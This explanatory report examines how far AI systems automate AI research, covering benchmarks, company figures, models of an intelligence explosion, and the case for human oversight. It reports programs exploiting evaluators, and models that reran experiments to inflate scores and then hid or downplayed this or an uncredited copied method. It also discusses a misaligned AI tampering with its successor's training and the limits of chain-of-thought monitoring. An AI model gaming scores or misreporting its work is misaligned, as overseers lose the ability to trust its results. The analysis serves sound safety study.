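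When Oved and colleagues counted only the programs that scheduled everything, AdaEvolve's lead over repeated sampling fell from fivefold to 2 percent. Only two of its 40 runs had found the trick of leaving some items unscheduled, so a researcher who ran it once would probably have missed the flaw. But once a run found the trick, selection spread it quickly, and in the worst run the 69 best programs all used it. On the data-copying task, the evaluator took its prices from the programs, and one program won by submitting prices that were too low.

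A person can fix errors like these after noticing them, for example by making the evaluator count the transactions. Qualities that people recognize but can't easily measure are harder to score. Tyler's example is code that other programmers can maintain. Unless the score rewards this, a search tends to return working code that nobody can follow. A search for strong AI would need a score for general intelligence that covers everything its makers care about. That score would also have to stay reliable across thousands of candidates that gain by exploiting any gap in it.

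## How well do AI systems now do the work of AI researchers?

AlphaEvolve and similar systems do well when people give them a task and a way to score the results. AI researchers also decide what to try and which problems are worth scoring, so a fair comparison has to cover more than programming. Anthropic ranks its jobs by how much judgment they require. New employees carry out tasks that others have specified, such as repairing a broken export button. More experienced employees get a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and work out the method themselves. The most senior people decide what the team should work on.

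AI research can be roughly divided into four levels, from lowest to highest: writing code, running an experiment that somebody has already defined, choosing the next experiment, and setting the question. Epoch AI uses a finer breakdown, listing more than sixty tasks and rating each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. But four levels are enough to show that AI does worse, and the evidence gets thinner, at the higher levels.

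### Writing code

Claude's share of Anthropic's code was more than 80 percent by May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company released a preview of its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as many lines a day to the shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Lines of code are a poor measure of work. A change that fixes a bug by deleting 200 lines counts for less than one that adds 2,000 unneeded lines, and the count leaves out the time colleagues spend reading the code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because the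 research group METR has shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Anthropic had a Claude model review its staff's sessions with Claude Code and count a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. One of these tasks was to find out why a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a few lines of text and access to the computers, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take a person two to three days.

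OpenAI has published lower figures with a more useful breakdown. *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on OpenAI's own researchers, estimates that agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The two companies' rates are not comparable, since Anthropic sorted tasks by difficulty and OpenAI by the time a person would need. OpenAI's results also varied widely by type of work. Some of the rates below come from a Russian-language summary, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

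| Kind of task | Share that OpenAI's agents completed on their own (%) |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79 |
| Answering technical questions | 72 |
| Launching training runs | 35 |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29 |
| Writing the code that runs and serves finished models | 25 |

Two of the three lowest rates are for building software, supposedly AI's strongest area. Watching a training run is mostly reading and reporting, while the software that serves a model has to be fast and correct on many chips, which probably explains some of the difference. The rates also depend on what people choose to delegate. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks as the models improved, so the rise since March could understate or overstate the models' progress. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that over the six months before OpenAI's September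 report, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours.

Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though they did not all agree. Claude also reviews every proposed code change. When the company ran this review on old changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's public website. Human engineers had missed all of these bugs.

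### Running an experiment that somebody else has defined

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test. The model must make code that trains a small AI run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x. By April 2026, Mythos Preview reached about 52x. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

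Anthropic cautions against reading 52x as a speedup of real training, because the number depends on how inefficient the starting code was. AlphaEvolve sped up a piece of Gemini's training code, which Google's engineers had presumably already worked on, by 23 percent. The human figure of 4x also comes from one working day, and a person with a month would surely do better. Still, the test has stayed the same for a year, so the rise from 3x to 52x is a real improvement in the models, and they are far ahead of what a person does in a day at making code run faster.

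A speed test has a single score, but a useful model needs many abilities, and training that improves one can weaken another. In *PARETORSI-GYM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can manage this trade-off by choosing training data. Each agent started with a small language model of 3 to 7 billion weights and searched Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets, for examples in mathematics, code, science, medicine and finance. Over five rounds, it trained the model on its selection, saw the scores in all five subjects, and revised the selection. The training method stayed fixed apart from a few settings. At the end, Wang and colleagues scored the models on questions the agents had never seen.

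The best agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, raised the average score on those questions by 2.3 points. OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol raised it by 0.6, and CheetahClaw, an open-source agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash, lowered it by 0.3. Wang and colleagues' headline figure for the best agent is a gain of 9.2 percent, but this is an average of relative gains, which gives a lot of weight to subjects where the starting model was weak. The largest gain was in medicine, where one model's score rose from 23.7 to 38.5 percent, an increase of 14.8 points, or 63 percent in relative terms. The same model's score fell by 4.3 points in mathematics.

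In seven of the nine pairings of agent and model, the agent's best version came before the last round, so extra rounds often made the results worse. The scaffold mattered about as much as the model running in it. With the same model, gains ranged from 0.2 to 4.3 points depending on the scaffold. Wang and colleagues compared the agents with the untrained starting models, not with people, so we can't tell from this comparison how a human data team would have done with the same budget.

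### Choosing the next experiment

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents planned their own experiments on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a gap in performance that they managed to close:

share recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The gap to be recovered is the difference between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of this gap in roughly a week. The AI agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, recovered 97 percent. If the weak supervisor scored 60 percent and the strong model 80 percent, these results would correspond to scores of 64.6 and 79.4 percent.

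The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Anthropic adds that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells. The agents also worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing, while two people working a forty-hour week would put in about 80 hours. The comparison has practical value because Anthropic can buy another 800 agent-hours much more easily than it can hire ten more researchers, but it does not show that an agent accomplishes more in an hour than a person does.

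Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, made a more even comparison. They wanted to measure one part of research taste, the skill of designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them, without also measuring skill at coding. They therefore split the work between two roles:

1. The Researcher, either a person or the model under test, describes an experiment in words.
2. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. It does not know whether it is working for a person.
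3. The Researcher reads the report and picks the next experiment.
4. The run ends after 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip, or after five days.

The eight tasks included choosing text for training, training small language models and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that future models cannot learn the answers. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each to review the relevant research first. At least two experts attempted each task without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt became the human standard for that task.

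The measure is a compute multiplier, like the one used for algorithmic progress, but applied to the compute spent on experiments. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, equivalent to matching the expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

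The 95 percent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between them. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more. The best models' multiplier, which reflects how quickly they reach a good result, has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, regardless of the compute they used, has not accelerated in this way and doubles about every 15 months.

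The experts still had some advantages. The strongest of these experts began by measuring how much a score varied when they repeated the same run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom dropped an idea partway through, while the experts mostly changed one thing at a time.

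Neither the models nor the human experts invented much. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI search the literature and sort 540 of the models' submissions by originality. Most of the better ones combined published techniques, a few altered one, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. Nor did any of the experts' submissions, of which 20 percent tuned an existing recipe, 72 percent combined published techniques, and 8 percent altered one. TasteVal therefore compares people and AI at competent but unoriginal research, perhaps because 40 hours on one chip is too little for invention or because the tasks did not call for it.

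The tasks were also tidier than real research because they gave an accurate score, usually within ten minutes. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and gave the models only a description of the goal. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts could see the scores, and they might well have done worse without them too.

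Anthropic also compared Claude models with its own researchers at choosing what to do next. It collected 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026 in which a researcher had taken a detour that did not help. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

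These were moments when the researcher had gone wrong, which made it easier for the model to win. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and the models won only about 20 percent of the time. A model that won 64 percent of the first kind and 20 percent of the second would match the researchers overall only if about two-thirds of their decisions were poor. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is better evidence that the models are improving than the 64 percent is that they outperform researchers, and even the rise depends on one Claude model's judgment of another.

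### Finding something new

For all the best results so far, someone had defined a numerical score for the problem before the AI started. Epoch AI's InnovationEval also has a score, but an agent cannot raise it much by tuning. It tests whether AI can discover a training method as good as one that human researchers recently published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, when the human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access.

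On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and at equal training times, excluding gains that broke the spirit of the task, it achieved only 15 percent. Even that seems to have come from existing methods that Sol had copied. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good one, and their transcripts show they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the reruns in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A company that used such agents would have to check everything they reported, which would take up some of the time the agents saved.

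GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was finishing the work. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, but both scored lower than SDPO. Astra did best, by rebuilding part of SDPO without saying so. Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it and gave up after several bad experiments. So the models have trouble making a known idea work, in addition to the difficulty of coming up with one.

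SDPO is only one human method, and it sets a demanding standard. It succeeded, while most researchers' ideas for new training methods presumably gain little and never become papers. Epoch AI did not test a human team starting from the same place with 3,000 chip-hours, and such a team might not have matched SDPO either. The misleading write-ups are a more solid finding, because they do not depend on which human method the models had to match.

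In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that a language model can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was trained on. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, chips for experiments and open access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would for a conference, scoring them from 1 to 6.

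The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the persona paper a 2 and the other a 1. They criticized odd choices of data, conclusions that did not follow, and writing that obscured what the agents had done. One agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

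The agents did the engineering well. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers, and people stepped in only for things like credentials, a bug in the scaffold, a deadline extension and a request for a more readable draft. The human researchers also liked the agents' surveys of earlier work, and found that the agents' first hypotheses were close to their own starting hypotheses.

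The agents went wrong after that. They tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped the ambitious ones within ten hours, and never seriously changed course. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* also reports that an AI reviewer rejected every draft the agents sent it over fifteen rounds, raising many of the same problems as the human authors. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without rethinking the experiments.

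Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 on TasteVal, a little below the best experts, when it chose experiments with a clear score to aim at. But when it had to decide for itself whether it had answered the question, its papers received scores of 1 and 2. The reviewers may have been harsher because they knew that an AI had written the papers and because they had answered the same questions in their own way. Ordinary reviewing is also erratic. When NeurIPS repeated its review process with a second committee, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected. But scores of 1 and 2 are far from the borderline where this inconsistency matters, and both reviewers reported high confidence.

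Two papers are a small sample, and labs have released stronger models since. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when tested on one of the questions in a different scaffold. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's summary in AI as Normal Technology, points out that speculation about imminent self-improving AI has relied mostly on tests with easily checked answers.

### How much of the companies' research does AI do?

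In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models did the rating, which is a reason for caution, because models that exaggerate their experimental results might also exaggerate their share of the work. The percentage also does not measure the importance of the work. If Claude led the least important quarter of the tasks, progress would still depend mostly on people.

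*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its agents were then logging 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labor, up from less than one in June. By October its median researcher was using about $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, and the top tenth used $23,000 or more.

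Agents' running time includes hours spent on dead ends, and eWeek points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much running time yields 3.1 times as much science. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but researchers also had more compute, so the agents may not account for the whole increase. These figures don't measure how fast a whole company progresses, but METR's best estimate, as reported by Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did a year ago.

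OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's people or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its compute. A typical respondent would therefore give up four members of a ten-person team to keep the agents. These answers are opinions, but they come from people who use the agents every day and, unlike counts of lines of code, they estimate how much staff or compute the agents could replace.

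The same staff still credit people with most of the ideas. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that those who worked on safety and the later stages of training attributed all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to humans. The pretraining staff had developed some of their main ideas with Codex, and one said that the agent had suggested important ones. Most of the staff thought they were better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing. One was confident that they judged ideas better than AI but doubted that this would last long.

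People chose the research question in every test described here, so none of them measures how well AI can set one. TasteVal deliberately leaves out the choice of problem, and even Kirgis and colleagues' agents received their question from the original authors. Epoch AI has come closest, by grading AI on the work its own staff do, which includes planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average across all these jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers a later round, in which the newer versions also fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

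AI companies seldom use AI for high-level research planning. OpenAI sorted its researchers' requests to their agents between January and August 2026 into six phases of research. Requests for high-level planning were rare, although use grew in every phase. Researchers may not trust the agents with planning, or may want to keep it for themselves. This fits with Sarma and colleagues' finding that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

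## Can human-led development keep pace?

The leading companies still leave research planning to people, while AI agents do more and more of the work that follows. These companies could go back to people working alone, keep people in charge of AI, or let AI run the whole process. Whether people can stay in charge without falling behind depends on how much the remaining human steps slow research down, and on whether a shortage of chips would limit its speed anyway.

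People working without AI would almost certainly fall behind, though people who direct AI would come closer to keeping pace with AI that works without them. Before agents arrived, researchers made severalfold gains in efficiency every year, but companies were more than doubling their staff and spending far more on compute at the same time. A company that gave up its agents would have to keep hiring at that rate from a limited supply of researchers, while its rivals would have agents that already work more hours than their human staff. By November 2026, OpenAI's research agents were putting in 5.7 workdays for every human workday, according to Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organization Apollo Research.

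### What a human step costs

Suppose a research project takes 50 working days, and people spend five of them choosing the question, approving the plan and judging the results. If AI does the other 45 days of work 50 times faster, that part shrinks to 0.9 days. The project then takes 5.9 days, so research goes about 8.5 times as fast as before. Even infinitely fast AI would leave the five human days, so the speedup can never pass 10. The general rule is

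speedup = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/s)

where h is the share of the original work that people keep and s is how much faster AI does the rest. This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering.

| Share of the work people keep | AI 2x faster | AI 10x faster | AI 50x faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3x | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 25% | 1.6x | 3.1x | 3.8x | 4x |
| 10% | 1.8x | 5.3x | 8.5x | 10x |
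| 1% | 2.0x | 9.2x | 33.6x | 100x |
| None | 2x | 10x | 50x | None |

In the example, the human part takes up 85 percent of the 5.9 days. Doubling the AI's speed again would save less than half a day, while halving the human part would save two and a half days. Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to keep removing human steps because each one they hand over to AI speeds up the process more than the last. With AI that is 50 times faster, cutting the human share from 20 to 10 percent raises the speedup from 4.6x to 8.5x, and removing the rest raises it to 50x. They cite an Anthropic estimate that Claude's sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input.

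The rule applies to a single project. A company can run more projects by hiring more people to direct them, but each one still takes as long. The delay matters most when projects build on each other, as successive models do.

The share of research that only people can do can also change. In Tadepalli's model, it shrinks as AI improves, at a rate set by a parameter μ. If μ is 0.5, each fourfold improvement in the technology halves the share, so a limit of 10x would become 20x. But output that is easier to produce can also create more work for people. Anthropic reports that its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, so somebody has to choose among them.

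### The compute limit

Faster thinking doesn't make a training run finish sooner on the same chips. To study how much this matters, economists use a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. Let K be the compute available for experiments and L the research labor, both human and AI, and count today's amount of each as 1. Research output R is then

R = (a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

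Here a is the weight given to compute, and ρ expresses how easily one input can replace the other. If a = 0.5, ρ = −1 and compute stays at 1, ten times as much labor gives R = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. With unlimited labor, the second term disappears and R = 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, so adding AI researchers could at most double the output of the same chips. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes K^0.5 × L^0.5, so a hundred times as much labor gives ten times the output, and output has no upper limit.

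The table also includes the two speedups from the previous example, 8.5x for people who still do a tenth of the work themselves and 50x for AI alone. Treating a speedup as extra labor is a simplification.

| Research labor | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.3x | 1.4x | 1.4x | 1.5x |
| 8.5x (people in charge) | 1.8x | 2.3x | 2.9x | 4.0x |
| 50x (AI alone) | 2.0x | 3.5x | 7.1x | 18x |
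| Unlimited | 2x | 5.7x | No limit | No limit |

How much slower a human-led company is than a fully automated one depends heavily on ρ. At ρ = −1, it works at about nine-tenths of the automated company's speed, because both are short of chips. At ρ = 0.6, it works at less than a quarter of that speed. Doubling the labor gives nearly the same result in every column, so we can't learn much about ρ from past experience with modest increases in staff.

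In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu try to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute between chips and staff. They used 27 yearly records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to see how the companies changed their mix of the two as computing became cheaper relative to wages. They report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, companies can readily replace one input with the other, and if it is below 1, a shortage of either holds back the work.

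Their first model counts all research compute. As its price fell, companies bought so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of spending, which gives a σ of 2.58, or a ρ of about 0.6. Their second model counts only experiments close in size to the best current models. The cost of these experiments rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them, as if researchers could not replace them. This gives a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

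Whitfill and Wu had to guess some of the inputs. Based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training each year. Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments and other research took most of OpenAI's development compute that year. The assumption weakens the second model most, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed.

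The two models differ on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. If AI became better than people at predicting the results of a large run from small ones, the second model's limit would loosen. In TasteVal, the best AI model matched the best expert's result with less than half the compute, which would have much the same effect as doubling the supply of chips for experiments. But all of TasteVal's tasks ran on a single chip, so they didn't test whether the lessons held in large runs.

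Other estimates come from other industries. Epoch AI, quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, cited a σ of 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. This corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which Epoch AI considered low enough that any software-only explosion would fizzle out. In the table, the ceiling at that value is 5.7x.

The formula treats the two inputs alike, which is a problem for any strict limit of this kind. At a = 0.5 and ρ = −1, unlimited chips could also at most double the output of today's researchers. Someone who fitted the same formula when people did arithmetic by hand would have concluded that computers could at most double the pace of research that depends on arithmetic. The formula may describe small changes around the present mix of inputs fairly well but still be a poor guide to very large ones.

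Newer work hasn't settled the matter. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that spending on compute drives the discovery of better algorithms, an assumption that rules out an explosion from software alone. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

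### When gains feed on themselves

Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who can then improve the software again. The possible size of this workforce comes from a calculation by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. OpenAI has enough chips for running models to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On research tasks of up to a working day, models used about 500,000 tokens, so

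10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 20 million researchers

The estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. It assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models and would use all the chips that now serve customers.

Whether such a workforce would keep speeding up depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues write A for the quality of AI software and E for research labor, and leave out limits on compute and data:

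dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The parameter λ measures how much extra labor speeds up progress, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the software improves. If AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1, and slows down if they are below 1.

Using data on past AI research, Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality then takes about three-quarters as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next four take 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and 1.5 months, and the software is 32 times better after 14 months. At r = 1, every doubling takes 4.5 months, and the same improvement takes 22.5 months. If λ were 0.62, r would be about 0.6, and the four doublings after the first would take 5.9, 7.7,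 10.1 and 13.3 months, for a total of 41.5 months.

Yudkowsky's k, the number of further improvements each improvement makes possible, addresses the same question. But if k is below 1, the chain of improvements has a ceiling, while software with r below 1 keeps improving, though more and more slowly.

The evidence that r is above 1 comes from three subfields of AI, with central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are wide, and two of the three include values below 1; the widest runs from 0.4 to 2.7. A λ of 1.40 also looks too high. It means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas the estimate from the chess program Stockfish was about a third faster. The most likely explanation is that compute was growing at the same time, so some of the gains attributed to researchers came from chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this bias.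 They also note a bias in the other direction, since most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run.

All of this assumes that AI has replaced researchers completely. Cunningham and colleagues examine whether progress could keep accelerating if people still take part and neither staff nor compute grows. They measure AI ability with an Epoch AI index that puts many benchmarks on one scale. Doubling the efficiency of training methods adds about 4.5 points to the index. Efficiency and research inputs have grown at roughly the same rate in the past, so progress sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double research output. That requires each point to raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

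The actual productivity gain has been closer to 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 along with Claude Code. Anthropic's research staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive by the spring of 2026, and 4^(1/16) is 1.09. Reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of more than ninefold, and even the fourfold estimate is probably too high. But the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points wouldn't show. If productivity had doubled over the last four points, the recent figure would be 19 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

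They also describe growth spurts that die out. Suppose training a model consists of two equally expensive processes, and AI can improve only one of them. If it cuts that one to a hundredth of its cost, the total falls by only about half, and further progress depends on improving the other process. Because AI helps most where results are easy to check, programming and mathematics could speed up sharply while fields with harder-to-check results improve much more slowly.

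The time that each round of improvement takes sets another limit. Ord (2026), a philosopher at Oxford, calls it the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In most models of an explosion, progress goes to infinity by a certain date. Ord shows that this can't happen unless the generation time shrinks toward zero. If each generation takes three months, a year has room for four. Even if the gains grew from 2x to 4x, 8x and 16x, the software would end the year 1,024 times better, an enormous but finite improvement. If the generations took six months, then three, then one and a half, and so on, infinitely many would fit into the year. Nobody expects that literally, since something would stop the process first.

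Ord's result shows how requiring human approval could limit the pace of AI development. If people had to spend two weeks approving each new model, there could be at most 26 generations a year, however clever the models became. This would rule out the most explosive kind of growth but still allow growth much faster than today's.

### How soon could people leave the loop?

A June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark describes three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls, perhaps because training can't produce the judgment of a great researcher, or because chips and energy run short. Favaro and Clark think this unlikely, since no ability they can measure has leveled off. In the second, AI does much of the development work while people set directions and judge results, and a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more. They think we are probably heading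 here. In the third, AI designs its own successors, and the pace depends on the supply of compute.

They expect AI to be able to do most of the work because most progress is incremental. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. In the years between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already good at this work. They argue that even if it never learned to choose good problems, each person would direct far more work than before.

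The evidence that AI progress comes from gradual work is mixed. Better training data was a large source of past gains, and it was built up over many years. But Gundlach and colleagues credited most of the progress they measured to two large changes. If they are right, AI that can do only incremental research would finish the work between big ideas faster, but further progress would then have to wait for the next one.

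Forecasts and targets for AI research differ partly because they describe different events.

| Who | When | Event | Forecast or target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) | August 2025 | Growth in effective compute triples by 2029 | 8% chance |
| Experts in the same study | August 2025 | The same | 20% chance |
| Jack Clark | May 2026 | An AI can train its successor entirely by itself | Over 60% by the end of 2028 |
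| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher that works under human supervision | Target of March 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues | September 2026 | AI completes research projects that take experts several months | Mid-2028, if the recent trend continues |

The first two rows come from a study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and Clark's forecast comes from Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The superforecasters and experts were asked about the speed of progress, while Clark's forecast was about AI's ability to build its successor. AI could gain that ability without progress tripling, for instance if chips were the main limit. The superforecasters and experts also answered before most of the progress in AI agents. Clark has seen more recent evidence from inside a leading company, though his company also benefits when people expect rapid progress.

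Pistillo and colleagues write that the companies expect to remove people from the process completely between 2027 and 2028. OpenAI's own statements don't go that far. Its target is an automated researcher that people supervise. The company says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that a rapid version is not necessarily worth pursuing.

### Reasons to accept a slower pace

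The main reason to keep people in charge of AI research is that nobody can yet be sure what an AI system would do in that role. If a misaligned system, one with goals its developers did not intend, ran the research, it could influence the training of its successor or tamper with the tests meant to catch the problem. Pistillo and colleagues call this a misalignment cycle, because each generation could pass the fault on to a more capable one. This could happen without an intelligence explosion if a company trusted a misaligned system with enough of the work.

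Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models at full speed for much longer. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) explains why monitoring is getting harder. OpenAI mainly monitors its models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The company avoids training that text directly, so that the model has no incentive to hide anything in it. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which the company has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any of it down.

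Delegated research can also be worse than it looks. Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method, for example, produced misleading write-ups. If that work had been safety research, a company could have relied on those write-ups when deciding to release a model.

Human control achieves little, however, if people approve work they haven't examined. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review at most about one in a million of all records. They add that companies already report teams accepting code changes without fully understanding them.

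How much people supervise is partly a choice. If each flagged record took a person 15 minutes, reading all 100,000 flagged each week would take 25,000 hours, or about 625 full-time reviewers. A company that spends billions of dollars on chips could afford that. The monitors flag only one or two records in a thousand, so reading every record would take more than 300,000 reviewers, which is not feasible. People can therefore supervise much more than they do now, but they will still depend on software to select which records they read.

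Human review also becomes less useful if the reviewers stop understanding the work. Chan and colleagues warn that people who take less part in research could lose the expertise they need to find and fix problems. Researchers whose only job is to approve results may be unable to judge them after a few years.

Going slowly could delay new medicines and other benefits. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is defense against other people's AI. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he expects securing those systems to take powerful AI too. This argument is strongest for systems that fix security flaws, and it doesn't require people to give up choosing research directions or deciding whether to release a model.

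### Competition

A company that keeps people in charge has to consider its rivals. Suppose two companies have the same chips. One has a six-month lead at its human-led pace, and the other lets AI run everything. At the speeds in the compute table, the automated company catches up in about four months if ρ is 0, but needs more than five years if ρ is −1. The compute limit therefore matters as much for competition as for an explosion. If chips are the main constraint, a careful company can keep its human steps without quickly losing its lead. Otherwise, a rival may overtake it before its next model is ready.

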